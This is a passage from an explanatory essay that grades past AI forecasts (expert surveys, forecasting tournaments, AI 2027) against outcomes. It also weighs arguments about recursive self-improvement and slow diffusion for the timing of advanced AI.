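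| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | Not by early 2023 | Disputed; about on time if the chatbots of 2023 count |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | On time; Levermore did not yet count it in February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | Five years too slow; date disputed |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | Five years too slow; graders agree it happened |
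| Transcribe speech like a human | 2026 | 2022 | Four years too slow; graders agree it happened |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | Four years too slow; graders agree it happened |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | Four years too slow; graders agree it happened |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | Four years too slow; disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Not by 2023 | Disputed: an AI beat the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
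| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | Not by 2023 | Disputed, because the test requires an expert listener |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | Not by 2023 | Disputed, because people usually help to make AI songs |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Not by 2023 | Probably too fast |

Alexander counted six forecasts that were too fast and six that were too slow, and saw no consistent bias. But the errors differed by horizon. Of the ten forecasts with a median below ten years and a clear outcome in his grading, eight were too fast, counting delays as short as six months, and two were on time. The six that were clearly too slow all had a median of exactly ten years. Licklider's and Gates's versions of Amara's law predict this pattern.

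However, Alexander graded the list in 2023, when a forecast for 2026 could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. The ten-year result depends on the other nine milestones with that median. If at least two of them were feasible by mid-2026, most of the fifteen forecasts were too slow; otherwise, most were too fast.

There is a reasonable case that two of the milestones were met. DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set in 2020, although both graders counted that milestone as unmet. The State of AI Report marked its forecast that an AI-generated song would break into a leading music chart in 2024 as correct, but the chart may not have been the US Top 40, and people may have helped make the song. The ten-year forecasts therefore lean towards underestimating the pace of progress, but this conclusion depends on disputed judgements.

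The subject of the forecasts may matter more than their horizon. Four of the five milestones that AI had clearly missed by their median forecast date involve games or robots, while most of the six it reached early involve language or code. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly than expected in games and robotics. The researchers happened to give the shorter horizons to laundry and several games.

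The result also depends on how the question was asked. Other researchers gave the probability that each milestone would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median for the school essay was 25% at ten years and 50% at twenty, so they gave it an even chance by 2036 instead of 2023. When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, they got 2026. If AI could write the essay in 2023, the first group's forecast was right, the combined forecast was three years too late, and the second group's was thirteen years too late.

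Levermore tested the direction of error differently, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability forecast for an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore then recalculated their score after lengthening or shortening all their expected times to milestones by the same factor.

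| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

One reviewer judged that ten milestones had happened after about six years, when the experts' forecasts implied about nine. Moving the forecast dates earlier or later made the score worse, so the forecasts had no large overall bias over that period. The test is rough because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had given. He also changed his verdicts on two milestones, playing StarCraft and explaining game moves, after readers objected.

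AI has already reached some milestones that were forecast for much later. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with a best human score of 90. The forecast was about 25 years too late, but counting it before 2050 would bias the tally towards the law's claim that people underestimate long-run change.

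When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts looked much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened by 2023, all earlier than the new panel expected and some before the survey was even taken. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more that the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so the only errors anyone could find in 2023 were forecasts that were too slow. The number of milestones reached unexpectedly early is better evidence that the forecasts were too slow. For eight of the 32 milestones, the panel had given less than a 10% chance that AI would reach them so early, and well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such cases at most. Alexander suggests that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year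 they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, but it would have moved six if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

### One to three years ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks (standard tests) for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Models improved slightly more slowly than forecast at resisting deliberately misleading images.

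The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, ran a larger tournament with 169 participants in 2022. Some were experts in the tournament's subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to four AI results that then occurred.

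| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress over horizons of up to three years, which contradicts the short-run half of Amara's law. The four results are not independent. They all came from progress in language models, so a forecaster who didn't foresee that progress would have missed all four.

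The same tournament's forecasts of climate technology predicted faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress over two or three years can't explain both sets of errors.

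Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 gave better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the answers of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030, so the group was unlikely to underestimate AI out of general scepticism.

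| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the start of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
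| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

Some of these starting points soon went out of date. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score rose to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some respondents knew this when they answered.

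Faulty tests may explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a score of 88% may have been close to unreachable even for a model that solved every problem correctly.

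Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had slightly overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. For 2026, she named five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. In August, she reviewed these forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

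AI was furthest ahead in mathematics. Cotra had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and several systems earned perfect scores. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. People still disagreed about whether an AI could write a publishable paper on such a result. A model had completed a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but none had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to help her judge the results, and she noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

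The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two of the panel's forecasts about METR's time horizon, here the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave it an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

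These two answers are inconsistent if growth is exponential. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Even linear growth at the pace of the experts' first forecast would reach eight hours in 2028. They may have expected progress to slow or thought such long tasks would be hard to measure. But people with exponential growth bias would make the same mistake, giving a sensible near-term forecast and a long-term one that is too slow.

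Neither forecast is due yet. Some of the panel's other forecasts will be awkward to score when they come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts, on average, expect 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matches the state of AI. That is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not a 23% probability of rapid progress.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that were too fast

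In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland published *AI 2027* with several colleagues. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate programming and then become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with what happened in 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

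The graders estimated how fast each quantity was progressing relative to the scenario. For example, if the scenario has a score rising from 10 to 30 in twelve months and the actual rise takes eighteen, progress is at two-thirds of the predicted pace. The graders grouped the quantities into categories and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three years and one month.

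The figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the graders did not want to dominate. A preliminary update in July 2026, calculated separately, also put the pace at about 75%.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures. Scores rose from about 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on the curve used. The lower figure uses a curve from a graph published with the scenario, and the higher one uses a version of the curve that corrects an error.

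A score of 65% shows that the scenario was too fast, but not that its authors' best guesses were too fast by the same amount. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for full automation of coding is in the early 2030s.

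Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which covered the following five years. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) revisits that forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. But he also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

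In 2020, Cotra built a model to forecast transformative AI. According to a retrospective quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year when the rate was about 200%. Over five years, her rate would produce a 3.7-fold improvement, compared with 243-fold at 200%. She based her estimate mainly on research on an older image-recognition task where most of the easy improvements had already happened.

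Bold public claims about a single year have done worse. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, using its own definition of the term. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) found that his one-year forecasts were weaker where he had relied on a few optimistic experts and better where he could extend a numerical trend.

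### Ability, revenue and effect

Forecasts of AI revenue were too low, whereas Greenstein's argument about friction implies that they should have been too high. According to Epoch AI, the people in the 2025 survey probably expected faster near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they forecast only about half the annualised revenue that the three companies reached. The question used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, so the true starting point was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

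*AI 2027* was closer. It forecast $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. One of the graders later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the June date in the scenario. The scenario forecasts $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company at the end of 2026.

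Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. Forecasts of those gains look too fast, although few people have published any that can be scored. The *AI 2027* team expected AI to speed up research on AI software more than it did by the end of 2025, and attributes the gap mainly to having overestimated the effect at the start of the year. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their output of code, but that figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Kokotajlo's about propaganda and the 2025 survey's about public concern were also too fast.

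The main results are as follows.

| Forecast | Horizon | Quantity | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | 20 years | Machines able to do any human work | Too fast by at least 41 years |
| 2016 survey, medians below ten years | 3 to 7 years | Narrow tasks | Eight of ten too fast |
| 2016 survey, medians of ten years | 10 years | Narrow tasks | Six of fifteen too slow, several others disputed |
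| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 3 to 4 years | AI at Diplomacy, chip controls | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 10 months | Mathematics and exam questions | Too slow |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Up to 3 years | Mathematics and language benchmarks | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | 1 year | Five benchmarks | Two too slow, one too fast, two about right |
| 2025 survey | 1 year | Revenue | Too slow |
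| 2025 survey | 1 year | Public concern | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Up to 9 months | Benchmarks, computing power, revenue and speed of research | Too fast overall |
| Cotra, 2026 | Up to 1 year | Ten tasks | Too slow so far |

Forecasts for one to three years ahead erred in both directions, so they don't support a general rule that people overestimate AI in the short run. But all of those in the table came due between 2022 and 2026, when AI was improving unusually fast. One-year forecasts from a period of slower progress, such as the 1970s, might well support the rule. The source of a forecast also matters, as it did with energy, because Musk had a product to sell and the tournament's participants didn't.

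### When forecasters change the date

People often cite changes in AI timelines as evidence that earlier forecasts were wrong. The timelines in the surveys that Grace and her colleagues began in 2016 have changed a lot.

| Survey | Even chance of AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
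| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | – |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the first date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI companies released far more capable chatbots in that year, so a large revision was reasonable. In the most recent survey in the table, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the date moved another five years earlier.

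Nobody can tell yet how accurate these dates are. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, all of them were too late, and the later surveys were closer than the earlier ones. If it arrives in 2070, all the dates in the first column were too early, and each revision made the forecast worse.

The revisions also look smaller beside the gap between the columns. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey. The difference in wording changed the forecast about five times as much as a year of rapid progress did.

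Repeated revisions in the same direction are some evidence of bias, because if forecasters fully used what they knew, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Researchers who keep moving their forecast dates earlier may be responding too slowly to new evidence. But three revisions, made by panels with mostly different members, are only weak evidence of this.

Other forecasts have moved later instead. By July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, later than they had before. Their definition is much less demanding than the surveys'. It requires a system that can, among other things, pass a university entrance test and play video games. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029. When he began writing *AI 2027*,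 he had expected it around 2027, a date that has not yet passed.

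## What the record implies for dates of advanced AI

People use Amara's law to argue for both later and earlier AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability). Some say the present excitement about AI is typical of the short run, so advanced AI will arrive later than forecasters expect. Others say people always underestimate how much can change in ten years, so it will arrive earlier.

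### What each argument assumes

People have long made the first argument about AI. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts partly because he had come across the view that people had repeatedly over-hyped the field, and that this should affect how we treat current forecasts.

For a forecast about 2036, the two arguments need different assumptions.

| Assumption | "AI will arrive later" | "AI will arrive earlier" |
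|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Ten years is still the short run, as in Ridley's version | Ten years is already the long run, as in Gates's version |
| Quantity | Something that friction delays, usually adoption or effect | Something that grows exponentially or builds on itself |
| Who is biased | The forecaster who chose 2036, not only investors and journalists | The forecaster who chose 2036, not only the general public |
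| Earlier correction | The forecaster has not already allowed for hype | The forecaster has not already allowed for exponential growth |

Neither argument applies to every forecaster. Excitement probably doesn't explain why someone expects advanced AI in 2060, so the first argument gives little reason to move that date to 2070. Someone who has extended an exponential trend in computing power has already allowed for the growth that most people miss. Moving that person's date earlier could repeat the mistake Gerard O'Neill made about space colonies, when he corrected for other people's caution just before progress slowed.

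Greenstein's Digitopoly column applies Amara's law to language models without giving a date. He writes that people at first focus on direct improvements, such as better comprehension and more accurate models, but that the larger effects will come from firms reorganising around them. He thinks nobody can forecast those effects, so his argument gives no reason to expect a particular capability sooner.

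The record of ten-year forecasts suggests that forecasters should widen their range of dates for advanced AI, whereas Amara's law, applied as a whole, implies that they should narrow it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI capability will arrive by 2028 and a 10% chance that it will arrive only after 2056. If people expect too much in the short run and too little in the long run, both figures are too high, and the forecaster should move probability from both ends towards the middle.

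### A forecast for 2036

Suppose someone in late 2026 predicts that an AI system will first be able to complete any month-long software project without help in 2036. In Mullins's study, 16 of the 47 ten-year forecasts succeeded, which generally meant that the event happened within three years of the forecast date. If AI forecasts were equally accurate, there would be about a 34% chance of reaching this milestone between 2033 and 2039.

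That share is uncertain because it comes from only 47 forecasts. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 48%. Even this is too narrow, because the forecasts come from at most 16 documents, and one wrong assumption can make every forecast in a document wrong. If the 47 contained only as much information as 20 independent forecasts, the interval would be 17% to 56%.

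The sample also covers many subjects besides technology, and Mullins does not give success rates by subject for ten-year forecasts alone. Across all horizons, 17 of 91 forecasts about the economy succeeded, about half the rate for technology. Forecasts based on expert opinion, as many AI timelines are, succeeded about as rarely as the economic ones. Forecasts of when AI will affect national output may resemble the economic forecasts and deserve a wider range of dates than forecasts of what AI can do, which may resemble the technology ones.

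Turning a success rate into a full forecast requires assuming a shape for the distribution of waiting times. The table uses a distribution in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a 50% chance of the event by 2036.

| Share of probability in 2033–2039 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2029 | 2036 | 2068 |
| 34% | 2030 | 2036 | 2051 |
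| 48% | 2032 | 2036 | 2045 |

The late dates vary much more than the early ones because there is a limit to how early a technology can arrive but none to how late. Assuming a different shape for the distribution would change the earliest and latest dates, and 47 successes and failures cannot show which shape is right.

These results show that a confident forecaster should widen the range. Someone who was 80% sure that each forecast would be right to within three years would have expected about 38 of the 47 to succeed, but only 16 did. Even with the success rate at the top of the first confidence interval, more than half the probability lies outside 2033–2039.

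The evidence for moving the central date is much weaker. Mullins does not report how many of the 31 failed ten-year forecasts gave dates that were too early and how many gave dates that were too late. Even if she did, the split would have to be at least as uneven as 22 to 9 to differ from an even one at the usual 5% significance level. The 2016 survey of AI researchers is a closer comparison, and its ten-year forecasts tended to put milestones too late, especially in language and code. That might justify a somewhat earlier date for a software capability, but several of the milestones are disputed.

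### How the definition moves the date

The same person could reasonably give one date for a capability, a later one for its adoption and a still later one for its effect. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows how large the differences can be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered a contest that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to require large-scale use by 2043. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. The last row of the table combines five of the steps.

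| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions do not derail it | 38% | 0.4% |

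On these figures, the two software advances are sixty times as likely as the whole sequence (24% versus 0.4%). Two people who each quoted one of these figures might appear to disagree completely, although both figures come from the same estimate.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise an objection to their own final figure, that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they allowed for success at one step making the next more likely. The contest's judges gave probabilities between about 10% and 45% for AGI by 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so the incentive to promise early results doesn't affect everyone who works for an AI company.

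### The case that diffusion stays slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a long delay between advances in AI and their effects on society. Their 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain connecting them. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. They say this would still be true if AI began to improve itself.

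In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that work done with AI was about 25% more productive. Many people can therefore use a technology while its effect on the economy remains small.

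He also argues that slow adoption can hold back the technology itself. AI has largely finished learning from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Driverless cars took decades partly for this reason.

More recent evidence also shows small effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected.

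*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is compatible with both views, so the executives' answers can't show which is right.

### The case that AI research removes the delays

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on feedback that electricity lacked. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over both programming and AI research, and each generation of AI helps produce a better one sooner (cited in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

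Most of the friction in Greenstein's account would not slow the use of AI to develop better AI. The companies that build AI also use it for their own research, so they don't have to persuade outside customers, such as hospitals, to change their purchasing rules. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work. It adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and may never do so.

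Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration, because research usually becomes harder as the easier improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues ask when feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

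Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The measure of capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
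2. The effect of AI on research effort is the proportional increase in effort when AI gains one ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for this figure.
3. The effect of algorithms on AI is about 6.5, so a 15% improvement in efficiency adds about one point.

The feedback is therefore strong enough if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. That extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds another point, and so on.

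For a rough comparison, they used an Anthropic survey in which engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown a benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and their labour is only one part of research, so the true figure may be lower.

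However, the 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and cite a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

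The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites estimates of yearly progress in algorithms as high as tenfold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% with tenfold progress and rise to about 18% with 2.5-fold progress. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

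*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with the rate at which research becomes harder. In this model, the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons without self-amplifying feedback. Measuring the speed of progress would therefore not show whether the feedback has become self-amplifying.

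An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 1 unit of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Further improvement can't bring the total below 1 unit, so overall efficiency can at most double. A shortage of computing for experiments could have a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra research labour could make up for such a shortage, but their results were inconclusive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that AI is improving itself but argues that this will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

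### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

Defenders of the slow view can accept that AI research may accelerate. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in models from wider economic change, and suggests that better models may remove fewer of the obstacles to deployment than people assume. A much better model could design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it was safe. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may accelerate first in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while improving more slowly at less well-defined work.

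People who expect fast change can reply that much of the delay in adopting past technologies came from work that people had to do. Factory owners, for example, had to wait for engineers who knew how to redesign a factory around electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI could do this kind of work itself, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, training the staff and planning the new layout. It would shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour much more than delays caused by laws, construction or the time an experiment takes. Electricity's forty-year delay had both kinds of cause, so it is a poor estimate of the delay for AI and could be too high or too low.

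AI capabilities and adoption also affect each other. AI companies need revenue and investment to pay for the computing that produces better models, so slow adoption could delay new capabilities, while fast adoption would bring them sooner. Public opposition could also delay them. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

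### Current timelines

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. His date and most of the others in the table concern capability. In the surveys, for example, AI researchers estimated what machines could do, not when employers will use them, and were told to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

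| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A single system passes a set of tests for "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of 2029 |
| Lifland, 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median in the early 2030s |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | Even chance by 2042 |
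| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all valuable work at human cost, on a large scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because some of them are about different events. Someone could expect AI to automate coding in 2029 and still doubt that it will do most physical work by 2043. But Kokotajlo and Lifland do disagree, since they forecast the same event a few years apart.

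Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert estimate was 20%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%. If this happened, a forecast based on the earlier trend would underestimate the pace of progress.

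### Making forecasts that can be checked

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) argues that the best evidence would come from testing several forecasting methods on many long-range questions, which takes at least ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began a similar test in his Expert Political Judgment project, in which he asked experts for forecasts covering one to 25 years. His questions were about politics and economics. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

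An AI forecaster could first define what is being forecast, including the test, the permitted cost and who will judge the result, and then give probabilities for the same events at several horizons. The figures below are invented.

| Event | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI completes 80% of a fixed set of month-long software projects | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
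| Adoption: half of large American firms use it for such projects | 1% | 8% | 30% | 70% |
| Effect: American labour productivity has grown by over 3% a year for five years | 2% | 6% | 15% | 35% |

Someone should also record a baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, before the outcomes are known, because nobody can recreate it fairly afterward. Muehlhauser found that old studies lacked this kind of baseline.

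To test whether forecasts are too fast or too slow, one can add up the probabilities at each horizon and compare the total with the number of events that happened. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chances of 40 events that would each count as faster change, first within two years and then within ten. If the two-year probabilities add up to 12 and eight events happen, the forecasts were too fast. If the ten-year probabilities add up to 20 and 27 events happen, they were too slow. Both results together would fit Amara's law. The totals would include the full probabilities given to events that had not yet happened.

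Forty questions are barely enough to distinguish bias from chance. If the questions were independent, a shortfall of four events at two years could easily be chance, but an excess of seven at ten years would be less likely to be. AI questions are not independent, because one unexpected advance can make many events happen early. Adding questions about batteries, medicines and other technologies would help distinguish a general bias from a surprise in one field.
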